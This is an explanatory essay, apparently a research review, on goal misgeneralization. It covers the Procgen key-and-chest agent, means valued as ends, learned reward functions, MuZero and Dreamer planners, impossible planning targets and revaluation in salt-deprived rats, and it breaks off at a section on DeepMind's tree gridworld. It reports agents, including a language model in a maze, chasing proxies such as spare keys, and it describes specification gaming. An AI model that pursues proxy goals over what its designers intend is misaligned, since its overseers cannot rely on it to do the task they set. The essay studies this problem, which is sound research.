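Langosco and colleagues point out that the proxies in their other games correlated perfectly with the reward in training. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy, because an agent that collected keys and never touched a chest would have earned nothing. But chests were so common in training that the agent often came across one on its way to the next key, as Barnett had intended, so it could score well with a strong attraction to keys and a weak one to chests.

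Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may be drawn to keys partly because collecting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests. An agent can't open more chests than it has keys, so it picks up keys at least as often as it earns rewards. The difference is probably largest early in training, when an unskilled agent may pick up a key and never reach a chest. Once the agent uses nearly every key, the two events are about equally common, so frequency may explain how the attraction started better than why it lasted. The experiment didn't vary frequency separately from other possible causes, such as how easily the network recognizes a key.

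Unrewarded chests may also have contributed, because an agent that has run out of keys keeps bumping into chests and getting nothing. The simple learner from the CoinRun example, which adds up the values of the concepts present and has a learning rate of 0.5, shows how this could make "chest" less valuable than "key". If opening a chest gives a reward of 10, the agent expects 0 the first time and gets 10, so "key" and "chest" gain 5 each. Then it touches a chest without a key, expects 5 and gets 0, so "chest" falls to 2.5. The next time it opens a chest, it expects 7.5 and gets 10, which raises "key" to 6.25 and "chest" to 3.75.

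If these two experiences keep alternating, "key" is worth about 8 and "chest" about 2 after the fourth opening, and the values continue toward 10 and 0. The chest, which is the intended object, loses credit because the agent often encounters it without getting a reward. A neural network can learn that a key and a chest produce a reward only in combination, so the real agent did not necessarily end up with this split.

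### How a means gains value

Picking up a key earns no reward, so its value has to come from what follows. Suppose the agent usually opens a chest 20 steps after it picks up a key, and its discount factor is 0.99 per step. The value function first learns that standing next to a chest with a key is worth almost 10. Temporal-difference learning then passes this value back to earlier steps, multiplying it by 0.99 each time. Once it reaches the moment when the agent picks up the key, that moment is worth

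10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2

This estimate is correct for the training levels, and an agent needs such estimates to plan toward distant rewards. But the value could attach to either "a key" or "a key when there is still a chest for it". Both concepts fit training equally well, because the agent never had more keys than chests. Only the second would remain a good predictor in the test levels.

In a hypothetical level with 3 chests and 6 keys, each chest gives a reward of 10, and opening the last chest ends the level. Once the agent has opened two chests and holds a third key, the other three keys are useless. Fetching each one takes a detour of 10 steps, 5 there and 5 back. With a discount factor of 0.99, one detour multiplies the value of the remaining reward by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which reduces it by roughly 10 percent.

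The table compares two ways of scoring the agent's plans. One adds the learned values from above (8 for each new key and 2 for the chest), discounting each by the time the agent takes to reach it. The other counts only the reward from the chest.

| Plan | Score from the values of "key" and "chest" | Score from counting chests |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the last chest | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Fetch one spare key first | 9.4 | 9.0 |
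| Fetch all three spare keys first | 22.2 | 7.4 |

The two methods rank the plans in opposite orders. In the training levels they would usually have agreed, because each new key also let the agent open another chest.

The real agent had even less reason to avoid detours. At its discount factor of 0.999, ten extra steps reduced the value of the remaining reward by about 1 percent, and all three detours reduced it by about 3 percent. The loss could become large in a level with a time limit.

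Designers could add training levels with surplus keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of this game as their most complex task, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels because they have so few chests. This helps explain why their regret-based method performed poorly on this task when it had to estimate the best possible score from play.

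### When the means gets into the reward function

So far, only the agent's learned values have been wrong. The designers' reward function was correct and gave no reward for a spare key. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine what happens when the reward function itself rewards a means to an end.

In the paper's main example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. Occasionally it gets a chance to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it loses 1, reaches a goal that gives a large reward, and returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state and lose 1 on every step.

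Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 percent per step. An agent that keeps going for the goal averages about 0.97 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5, then under this faulty reward function the agent gets 5 per step by staying there and only about 1.03 by going for the goal. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect in their example if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit. They haven't proved it for more complex environments.

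The mistake can easily enter a reward function that a program learns from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common methods assume that a choice reflects only the rewards within the options shown, although people also consider what each option will lead to. Marklund and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, the program then learns the person's value function and treats it as the reward function. They cite an Atari agent that another group trained with a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

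In a brain-like agent, the effect of further learning depends on which function contains the error. If only the value function overrates keys, a spare key brings less reward than the agent predicted, and value updates can reduce the attraction. If the reward function gives reward for keys, each spare key brings the reward the agent predicted, and further learning will preserve the attraction. The second case is specification gaming, even if the agent's behavior looks the same.

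### A planner that knows the key is useless

A brain-like agent with a good world model could count the chests and correctly predict that a fourth key will open nothing. But its decision depends on the valence of the plan, and "getting a key" may still have the positive valence it acquired in training.

The agent might still notice the conflict. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes the value function from a learned reward model, which predicts only the reward on a particular step. An agent with both can imagine fetching the spare key and then finishing the level. Its reward model predicts only the usual reward of 10 for the last chest, while its value function assigns the plan extra value for the key. Byrnes allows that the agent can find such inconsistencies by imagining what would happen, and then change one estimate to match the other.

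This gives the agent a way to stop wanting spare keys without fetching any, which the CoinRun agent lacked. But it works only if the agent imagines the plan through to the end and trusts its reward model over its value function. It could instead change its reward model to fit its value function and start to expect some reward from spare keys. Byrnes also thinks that only actual rewards can systematically direct desires toward particular things in the world. Until they do, the agent might want to make the same trip when it thinks of it as "getting another key" but not when it thinks of it as "getting a key with no chest".

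An agent can imagine its whole plan in a small maze. When the final reward is years away, it has to stop predicting at some point and rely on its value function for the rest. The value it assigns to a means is then useful because it stands in for consequences the agent hasn't predicted, but the agent has less opportunity to check that value.

Learning from experience is also harder here than it was with the empty wall. An agent that reaches a wall and gets nothing is disappointed immediately, but one that picks up a spare key still expects the reward to come later. If the agent counted each of the three spare keys as a separate failure, a learning rate of 0.5 would lower the value of "key" from 8 to 1 in a single level. But the failure becomes certain only when the level ends with keys left over, and by then the agent may attribute it to the end of the level, or to its own slowness in finding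 chests. In a task without a clear end, the agent could go on valuing useless keys indefinitely.

### Money, habit and wanting a means for itself

Money is the usual human example of a means that people come to value for itself. Barnett compared the surplus keys to the calories that people still crave now that food is plentiful, but money resembles the keys more closely because people have to learn to value it. Marklund and colleagues note that evolution, by contrast, may have built desires for food and play into animals because rewarding such means speeds up learning.

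Byrnes's "finders keepers" effect suggests how that appeal might persist. If "having money" predicted good things early on and kept predicting them, there would be no prediction error to move the value elsewhere. The person could understand that money matters only for what it buys and still feel pleased by a growing bank balance.

Someone who saves more than they can spend doesn't necessarily value money as an end. A retired person may keep transferring the same sum to a savings account each month out of habit. Or they may want the money in case of an expensive illness, in which case it is still a means. If they lie awake planning how to increase a fortune they know they will never use, the money has become an end.

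An artificial agent could have the same three reasons for collecting a spare key, and researchers can separate them more clearly. They would first make sure the agent correctly predicts that no chest is left for the key, which rules out collecting it as insurance. Then they would put the key where the agent can reach it only by a route that takes extra effort and that it has never used. A habit of turning toward nearby keys wouldn't be enough to get it there. If the agent works out the route and takes the key despite the effort, it wants the key as an end. If it picks up spare keys on familiar paths but ignores this one, habit is the better explanation.

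The Procgen agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, so it hadn't simply memorized a sequence of turns. But it had no separate world model for researchers to inspect, so the experiment can't show whether it knew that a key was useless.

The test would also need a matched maze without the key, to show that the agent wouldn't have gone that way for some other reason. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of 100 runs. About 97 percent of its moves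 were optimal, and three quarters of the suboptimal moves went toward the key.

In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs with the key present and 76 percent of runs in the matched maze without it, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 pairs of runs. Picking up the key required no detour, so the 67 percent figure is weak evidence of how strongly the model favored keys.

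These results show that a useless key can attract a language model, which may have picked up the association between keys and goals from text. They don't show whether the model pursued the key for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves. Similar probes could help with a brain-like agent, since researchers can learn something from its decision to fetch a useless key only if they know that the agent regards the key as useless.

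## Agents that plan with a learned world model

The Procgen agents in the coin, cheese and key experiments had no built-in planner. An agent that plans can predict where a series of moves will lead before it makes the first one, but it could still run past a coin, because it also has to judge whether the place it would end up in is worth reaching. Training can be consistent with more than one way of making that judgment, however well the agent predicts.

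### How such an agent chooses a move

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is one of the best-known planning agents. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, explain how it works. MuZero first turns the recent frames into an internal state, which is a set of numbers. For any move it considers, its model predicts the next internal state and the reward for that step. It can then feed the predicted state back into the model and imagine a further move. Roughly, a sequence of n imagined moves gets the score

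score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards, γ is the discount factor, and V(sₙ) is the value function's estimate for the state where the imagining stops. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search builds up a branching tree of such sequences. It spends most of its effort on moves that a learned policy suggests and on branches that have scored well so far. MuZero makes the most promising first move, looks at the new frame and searches again.

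During training, MuZero adjusts its predictions for the next few steps. It shifts predicted rewards toward the actual rewards, predicted values toward the rewards that followed plus a later value estimate, and its policy toward the moves its search visited most.

Unlike MuZero, agents in the Dreamer family plan with their world models only during training. As *MuDreamer* (2024) describes, Dreamer's world model learns to predict the reward, the next internal state and whether the episode will continue. An actor and a critic then learn entirely from sequences that the model generates. During play, the actor picks each move without a search. Researchers call this approach "background planning" and MuZero's search "decision-time planning". A brain-like agent scores a plan before acting on it, so MuZero is the closer comparison.

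### Why a perfect model doesn't settle the goal

Suppose two teams train the same planning agent on CoinRun. One team wants it to get coins and gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin. The other wants it to finish levels and gives a reward of 10 for reaching the end. In every training level the coin is at the end, so both reward functions give the reward at the same moment. If the teams also use the same levels and random seed, their agents receive identical frames and rewards, and the two trained networks have identical weights.

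If someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, where touching it still ends play, the agent can touch the coin or run on to the end, but not both. A perfect model of the game wouldn't help it choose between these goals, because the walls, enemies and jumps work the same way for both. The agent could use the model to work out exactly how to reach either place. MuZero and Dreamer also learn to predict reward, but their reward predictors learn from the training rewards, which are the same for both goals.

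Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. If the two goals diverge badly in other situations, and the training method could produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then it could produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in those situations.

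The lemma proves only that this can happen. A training method whose inductive biases favored the intended goal would avoid it. For planning agents, the open question is whether learning a world model shifts those biases toward the intended goal or away from it, if at all.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that researchers who know the agent's goals can extract this model from its policy. The paper notes that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, so neither method can identify an agent's goal from its model alone.

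### What a world model could still change

A world model could make the intended goal easier to learn by giving the agent a representation of the right object. Trinh and colleagues found that the internal state of their CoinRun agent didn't seem to represent the coin at all, but an agent that has to predict the next image can't ignore the coin as easily.

MuZero in its basic form may not have this advantage. Its model learns only to predict rewards, values and moves, and the wall predicts the CoinRun reward as well as the coin does. Anand and colleagues tried to reconstruct the screen from MuZero's internal states in two Procgen games. In Chaser, the states contained the character's current position precisely, but not its position several steps later. When they also trained MuZero to reconstruct images, it could predict the character's position across several steps.

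*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes a stronger claim for world models that capture cause and effect. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead. When the opponent was hidden, one such agent moved down and missed the ball. The paper argues that an agent with a causal model would watch the ball, because the ball's motion determines where the agent has to be.

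That works in Pong because the ball bounces off the agent's paddle wherever the opponent is, so the method has a separate mechanism to discover. The CoinRun training levels contain no event that separates the coin's effect from the wall's. The paper's method also reads the internal state of the simulated game, and an agent in the real world would have no equivalent.

Experiments on learned reward functions suggest that someone has to move an object before a model can learn that the object matters rather than its location, and that even this may not be enough. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several models were meant to learn from corrections to a robot's movements that a laptop mattered. All of them instead assigned importance to the area where the laptop and a cup had started out. When the corrections included moving the laptop away, one model came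 close to learning that the laptop mattered. Another still failed to link importance to the laptop, and the rest assigned it to too wide an area.

Such experience can also come about by accident. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a task in which an agent travels through water to a goal square and stops, and the ripples around it die down. A program learning the reward could mistakenly learn to reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. In one version, random obstacles sometimes stop the agent elsewhere, so the water calms even though the agent hasn't reached the goal. The paper includes this version because such stops give the program a better chance of detecting the mistake.

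A planning agent could produce this evidence deliberately by stopping early to see whether the reward comes. But it would first have to suspect that calm water might not be the goal, and an agent with a single confident reward prediction has no reason to suspect that.

### MuZero on new Procgen levels

Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on levels not used in training. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible and 1 the highest.

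| Agent | Average score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, a comparison agent with no model | 0.36 |
| The same agent, trained to make model predictions but not to plan | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later internal states | 0.64 |

The last of these results was the best reported on Procgen as of 2021. Learning a model accounts for more of the improvement than planning with it, since the score had already risen from 0.36 to 0.45 before the agent did any planning.

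These scores measure skill on new levels but don't show which goal the agent learned, because the test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was still at the end of the level.

The team also changed the reward function in tests with a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on those tasks and 26.5 percent on new ones. Q-learning succeeded 6.8 percent of the time on the new tasks. Low scores there are unsurprising, because the agents had no chance to learn what the new tasks reward. With further training on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1 percent and Q-learning 80.1 percent. But when the agents had started with 45 tasks, further training brought them to about the same level, 76.7 percent for MuZero and 78.1 percent for Q-learning. One explanation the researchers offer is that an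 agent that already knows how the arm moves must still discover the reward function.

### Targets that can't be reached

Some planning agents imagine states and then try to reach them as intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies what happens when a target is impossible. The experiments also appear in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024).

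In the main test environment, a character crosses a grid scattered with deadly lava to find a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. The part of the agent that proposes targets, called the generator, sometimes proposes a state that could never exist, such as a map without the character. It may also propose a state that is no longer reachable. For example, a character that already has the sword can't reach a state where it has only the shield, because it can't drop either item.

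Planners usually score a target as the reward expected on the way there plus the value of being there. If the target is impossible to reach, the score still includes that value, so a plan that cannot succeed can score very highly. Zhao calls the resulting behavior delusional.

The remedy is an added network, the evaluator, which learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. Its update rule is

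D(current state) becomes 1 + D(next state)

where D is the number of steps still to go. D is 0 at the target and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. For a target three steps away, the estimate settles at 3. For an impossible target, D never gets to 0, so each update pushes the estimate higher. The evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps up to a limit, and the planner can reject a target that it is unlikely to reach in time.

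Zhao takes half of the evaluator's training examples from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's own proposals. The examples are mixed because a common shortcut is to treat a state that the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target, and an evaluator trained only on such examples would rarely learn what an impossible target looks like.

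Zhao attached the evaluator to Skipper, an agent that plans routes through a set of imagined states, and trained it on 50 grids. About 3 percent of the states the generator proposed could never exist, and about 5 percent had become unreachable. With the evaluator, Skipper chose impossible targets much less often and did better on new grids, some with more lava than in training. The results come from 20 training runs per version.

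The evaluator also helped LEAP, an agent that plans a single chain of targets, so one impossible target makes the whole plan fail. LEAP failed so often on the 12-by-12 grids that Zhao reported its results on 8-by-8 ones. A third agent, Dyna, learns from imagined steps in the background and improved when it ignored the steps the evaluator rejected. Zhao also built a version for Dreamer but didn't have enough computing power to get results.

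The thesis describes goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning. Zhao says the work did not start from that idea, but argues that the evaluator should reduce goal misgeneralization because it can reject "mis-generalized targets".

An evaluator that judges only whether targets are reachable can reject a wrong goal only if that goal is also impossible. It might have stopped the agent that tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory display. But the CoinRun agent could reach the wall, and the mouse could reach the corner, so the evaluator would correctly judge both targets reachable and approve them.

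It could even make things worse. In the CoinRun training levels, there is never a coin halfway along, so the agent can't touch one there. If the generator proposed this target during training, the evaluator would learn to reject it. The evaluator might then keep rejecting it in the test levels, where the designers want the agent to touch a coin halfway along. The evaluator receives the current level as input, so it might detect the coin and accept the target, but Zhao's experiments didn't test this.

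### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a MuZero or Dreamer agent is trained with the coin or cheese in its usual place and then tested on levels where that object has been moved. The experiment looks feasible, since both kinds of agent have played Procgen.

Researchers could train MuZero, Dreamer and a PPO agent on the original coin and cheese levels, each with many random seeds. They should include versions of MuZero with and without image reconstruction, to test whether representing the coin matters. Then they would freeze the agents and move the coin or the cheese.

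Experimenters should score each agent on both the intended goal and the proxy. In their maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave a mouse one point the first time it reached the corner, but did not use this score in training. Mice that did badly at getting the cheese tended to score well on the corner, which confirmed that they could still navigate the mazes but were pursuing the wrong goal.

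A planning agent also has a reward predictor that researchers can test directly. They could compare the reward it predicts when the character is about to touch a coin in the middle of a level with the reward it predicts when the character is about to touch an empty end wall.

| What the agent does | Where it predicts more reward | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Runs past the coin | The wall | The agent learned the wrong goal, and planning didn't prevent it |
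| Runs past the coin | The coin | The reward predictor is right, but the policy or the value function outweighs it |
| Goes to the coin | The coin | Learning to predict the world favored the intended goal |
| Goes to the coin | The wall | The agent wants something else that the coin provides, such as a quick end to the level |

If the agent gets stuck instead, its world model has probably failed in the unfamiliar levels, which would be a capability failure.

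The second row would need a follow-up. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) finds that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it was trained on, and that the learned policy keeps the search close to moves the model predicts well. An agent that has always run right may therefore rarely consider turning back for a coin. Removing the policy's influence would widen the search but also make it depend on less accurate predictions.

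Varying the distance to the coin would be more informative. If the coin is two moves away, the search can simulate reaching it and count the predicted reward directly. If it is fifty moves away, the agent has to rely on its value function. An agent that took only nearby coins would probably have a sound reward predictor and a faulty value function.

A newer agent, Dreamer 4, would be a harder test. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. If every recording had the coin at the end of the level, then however long Dreamer 4 practiced in imagined levels, every reward in them would come from a predictor trained on the same ambiguous recordings.

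For a brain-like agent, the first row would be the most worrying result and the third the most encouraging. Neither would be conclusive, because these agents' concepts are much simpler than those Byrnes has in mind, and they would not be learning during the test. A second stage could turn learning back on and count how many empty walls each agent visits before it goes for the coin. MuZero might need fewer visits than PPO, because once its reward predictor changes, its search can use the new prediction in every plan that ends at a wall.

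## Salt-deprived rats: a learned value that changes without new training

In most of the earlier examples, an agent's values changed only after a disappointing experience. An agent that overvalued the CoinRun wall had to visit several empty walls first. Rats can sometimes change what they want without any new good or bad experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats to avoid a lever that signaled a disgustingly salty liquid, then made them want the lever overnight without another taste of the liquid.

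### The salt lever

The researchers fitted each of 12 female rats with a tube that could squirt liquid into the mouth. In training, a metal lever sometimes came out of one wall of the cage with a distinctive sound, followed by a squirt of 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, signaled a squirt of 17 percent sugar solution. A third lever signaled nothing. The squirts came whether or not the rats pressed a lever.

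The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, the researchers injected the rats with furosemide, a diuretic, and the hormone deoxycorticosterone. Together these imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency and produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) points out that laboratory animals almost never experience this state because their food contains plenty of salt.

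In the crucial test, the levers came out but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and all of them stayed within 8 cm of it. On the main measure, which subtracted the number of avoidance movements from the number of approaches, sniffs and nibbles, the salt lever now scored nearly as high as the sugar lever. Over 80 percent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws at the sight of the lever, as rats do when something tastes good.

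The rats treated the other two levers as before, so the injections hadn't just made levers in general more attractive. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to see another lever as attractive, but that can't explain why the salt lever became attractive and the third lever didn't.

The researchers didn't squirt the salt solution again until later that day. The rats now showed 40 times as many signs of enjoying it as on any earlier day, but tasting it didn't make the lever any more attractive. After the rats had free access to salt for several days, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they hadn't tasted the 9 percent solution since the test. Twelve rats is a small group, but essentially all of them changed in the same way, and the change was large.

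### Why a single stored value can't explain it

Suppose a rat's brain stored just one number, V, for the salt lever and changed it only by the simple value update. If each squirt in training gave a reward of −10, V would have settled near −10. The injections change how good salt would taste, but V can't change until the next squirt. The rat should therefore back away from the lever at the start of the test.

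If the squirts resumed and now gave a reward of +10, a learning rate of 0.5 would bring V to 0 after the first squirt and to 5 after the second. The rat might then begin to approach the lever, but the real rats approached it before the first squirt. The later loss of appeal is also hard to explain with one number, since the rats' most recent squirts had been pleasant.

The reward function can be a fixed rule that takes the body's salt level as an input, so the same taste is bad at one level and good at another. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), when rats in their normal state tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar did.

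The value function could also take the salt level as an input, but the rat would still have to learn how that input affects value. As far as the researchers knew, none of these rats had ever been short of salt, but in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes suggests that they may have been slightly short of it at times while growing up, and found slightly salty food especially good then. An ordinary value function might have generalized from those meals. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but he considers it worth checking.

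Zhang and colleagues describe the change with a formula that adds log κ to the cue's learned reward, where κ represents the current state of the brain's motivation circuits. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned reward is unchanged. If the learned reward is −3 and salt need raises log κ to 5, the cue's value rises to 2. But adding 5 to every cue would also make the sugar lever and the third lever more attractive. The formula works only if something else picks out the salt lever for the increase, which requires the rat to remember which taste the lever signals.

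### Working out the value from a world model

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, propose that the rat does this with a world model. On this account, the rat has learned that the lever leads to intense saltiness, and it recalculates the lever's value each time the lever appears.

They acknowledge a gap in this explanation. The rat can use a world model to predict what is coming, but all its memories of intense saltiness are unpleasant. An agent like MuZero, which learns to predict rewards from those it has already received, would correctly predict another salty squirt but wrongly expect it to be disgusting.

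A planner could avoid this mistake if it could run its real reward function on imagined events. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes doubts that a brain could do this. The reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones, and on large calculations in several brain regions, and he can't see how a rat would run all of that on an imagined situation.

The brain measurements fit an explanation in which the cue and the need have to combine. Robinson and Berridge used a separate group of 21 rats, divided among four conditions, to measure Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos was 1,700 percent above its normal level in salt-deprived rats that had seen the lever. Salt deprivation alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. Dayan and Berridge describe an earlier experiment that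 used a sound as the salt cue, so the rats had nothing to approach. Neurons in a related region still responded more strongly when the sound and the need occurred together. These results don't show how the brain computed the new value.

### Separate predictions, weighted by need

Byrnes proposed in 2020 that the innate part of the brain needs only a signal that salt is coming, and doesn't have to understand levers or imagine the future. A small learned predictor could provide this signal by learning, each time the rat tastes salt, which patterns of activity in the world model came just before. The predictor learns only whether salt is coming, so it doesn't need retraining when salt becomes desirable. Innate circuits then apply a rule such as "if the body is short of salt and salt is coming, give this thought positive valence".

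He has since marked the 2020 post as deprecated because of its mistakes, but he keeps this idea in his 2024 account. There he calls such signals visceral predictions, since they predict bodily events such as tasting salt or feeling sick. The value function's prediction of valence is separate and much larger.

This explanation also has to cover the gnawing, which never brought the rats any salt. Byrnes suggests that when innate circuits detect that something very good is about to happen, they encourage whatever the animal is thinking about. In nature, the animal would usually be thinking about the action that was producing the good outcome, but in this experiment the rat happened to be looking at a lever.

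Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, give a similar idea a mathematical form. Their model learns a separate value function for each kind of reward and adds them up according to current needs:

V(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ Vᵢ(x)

Here x is a situation, Vᵢ is the learned value of that situation for one kind of reward, and mᵢ is the animal's current need for that kind. The following made-up numbers assume that mᵢ for sugar stays at 1, while mᵢ for salt changes from −1 to 1 when the rat becomes salt-deprived.

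| Lever | Learned salt value | Learned sugar value | Total before the injections | Total after the injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Sugar | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the last two columns, the salt lever goes from repulsive to attractive and the other levers stay the same, even though no learned value changes. Millidge and colleagues argue that animals probably have some simple mechanism like this, because fruit flies adjust their behavior to their needs without a cortex to plan with. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons will specialize in kinds of reward. In recordings from only 19 neurons in one monkey, some did respond more to signs of food and others more to signs of juice, but the researchers call the test preliminary.

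### When rats fail to revalue

Other rats have failed a test that looks easier. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then disconnected the lever and chain and tested the rats when the animals were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the experiment pressed the lever much more. So the rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

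This is a problem for any explanation in which a rat works out the value of every familiar outcome afresh, and for the simplest version of the *Reward Bases* model. In that model, the value of water spreads back to the lever like any other value, so thirst should immediately make the lever more attractive, provided that the brain registered the sugar water as water.

The failure fits Dayan and Berridge's account, which distinguishes reactions to cues from actions an animal takes to get something. They think these actions may rely on memories of how good an outcome was, so the rat would have to taste it again in its new state to update them. Byrnes thinks the important difference is time. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. The rats working for sugar water had to press the lever, walk to a container and open its flap. Byrnes expects visceral predictions to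 fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps, whereas the value function's predictions reach much further back.

Opening the flap is a useful comparison because it is also an action. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but didn't open the flap. They had revalued opening the flap but not pressing the lever. This favors Byrnes's explanation, although the smell of food at the flap could have had the same effect. He reports that a 1995 follow-up experiment confirmed that experience with an outcome matters more for actions further from it.

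In another experiment, published in 1983, Dickinson and a colleague tested whether rats connect a new need for salt with the action that leads to salt. One door in the cage led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way around. The researchers then made the rats salt-deprived, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. The need for salt made the rats press more, but both groups pressed equally often. If the rats had used their world models to work out where the lever led, those whose lever had opened the salt-water door should have pressed more than the others. Byrnes interprets this to mean that merely being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that the lever was an obvious outlet for their excitement.

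Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) extend the salt result to food in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*. They let rats eat until they were full and measured the dopamine released in response to a food cue. Dopamine release fell rapidly, with no new pairing of the cue and the food. This doesn't settle the dispute, because every rat has been full before, and an ordinary value function could have learned that food cues are worth less in that state. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes's wider theory is also still "far from validated in its details".

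### What a brain-like agent could revalue

The Procgen agents had no equivalent of the rat's salt need. They pursued the same proxy in every test level, and nothing inside them could make the wall less attractive when the coin moved. If a brain-like agent had separate predictions and innate weights like those in Byrnes's theory, its designers could change a weight and immediately change which plans the agent favored, without further training. In his 2020 post, Byrnes suggested that programmers might build in predictors of this kind and reward an agent for thinking about the right things, but he didn't know whether that would be a good idea.

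This would help only with changes the designers had prepared for. The rats had taste receptors for salt and an innate rule that made salt good when the body needed it. In the *Reward Bases* model, an agent can switch at once to any reward function that is a weighted sum of the kinds of reward it has been learning about, and to no others. If designers train an agent to touch yellow lines but care only that it touches lines, their intention isn't one of those kinds of reward. The agent has no weight for it, and its body doesn't change when the designers want it to pursue a different goal.

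The rats were also right to expect salt from the lever, because it had signaled salt in training. In goal misgeneralization, the prediction may be wrong. Suppose the designers of a CoinRun agent include a separate predictor for touching coins. In training, the agent touches a coin only beside the end wall, so the predictor can learn to respond to the wall. If it does, and the designers later increase the weight on coins, the agent will pursue the wall more strongly. Changing the weight on an event changes how much the agent values it without correcting the agent's prediction of what leads to it.

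Long practice can also stop an animal from revaluing. Byrnes cites a 1982 experiment by Adams in which overtrained rats kept pressing a lever after its outcome had lost its value to them. He thinks value can spread from an outcome to the action that leads to it, as with the keys in the chest game. Someone who has often walked to a shelf for candy may start walking there without thinking of candy. If the action is appealing in itself and the outcome never comes to mind, changing the outcome's value has no effect. A brain-like agent with the same weakness might respond to a new weight when making a new plan but ignore it in its most practiced routines.

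## The tree gridworld: an agent that keeps learning after its goal does damage

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022), a paper from DeepMind, describes a simple agent that never stops learning. It corrected its wrong goal only after it had wiped out the trees it depended on. A brain-like agent would also keep learning, unlike the frozen Procgen agents, so it might drop a wrong goal once that goal reduced its reward, but the correction could likewise come too late to prevent damage.

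### From clumsy chopping to sustainable chopping

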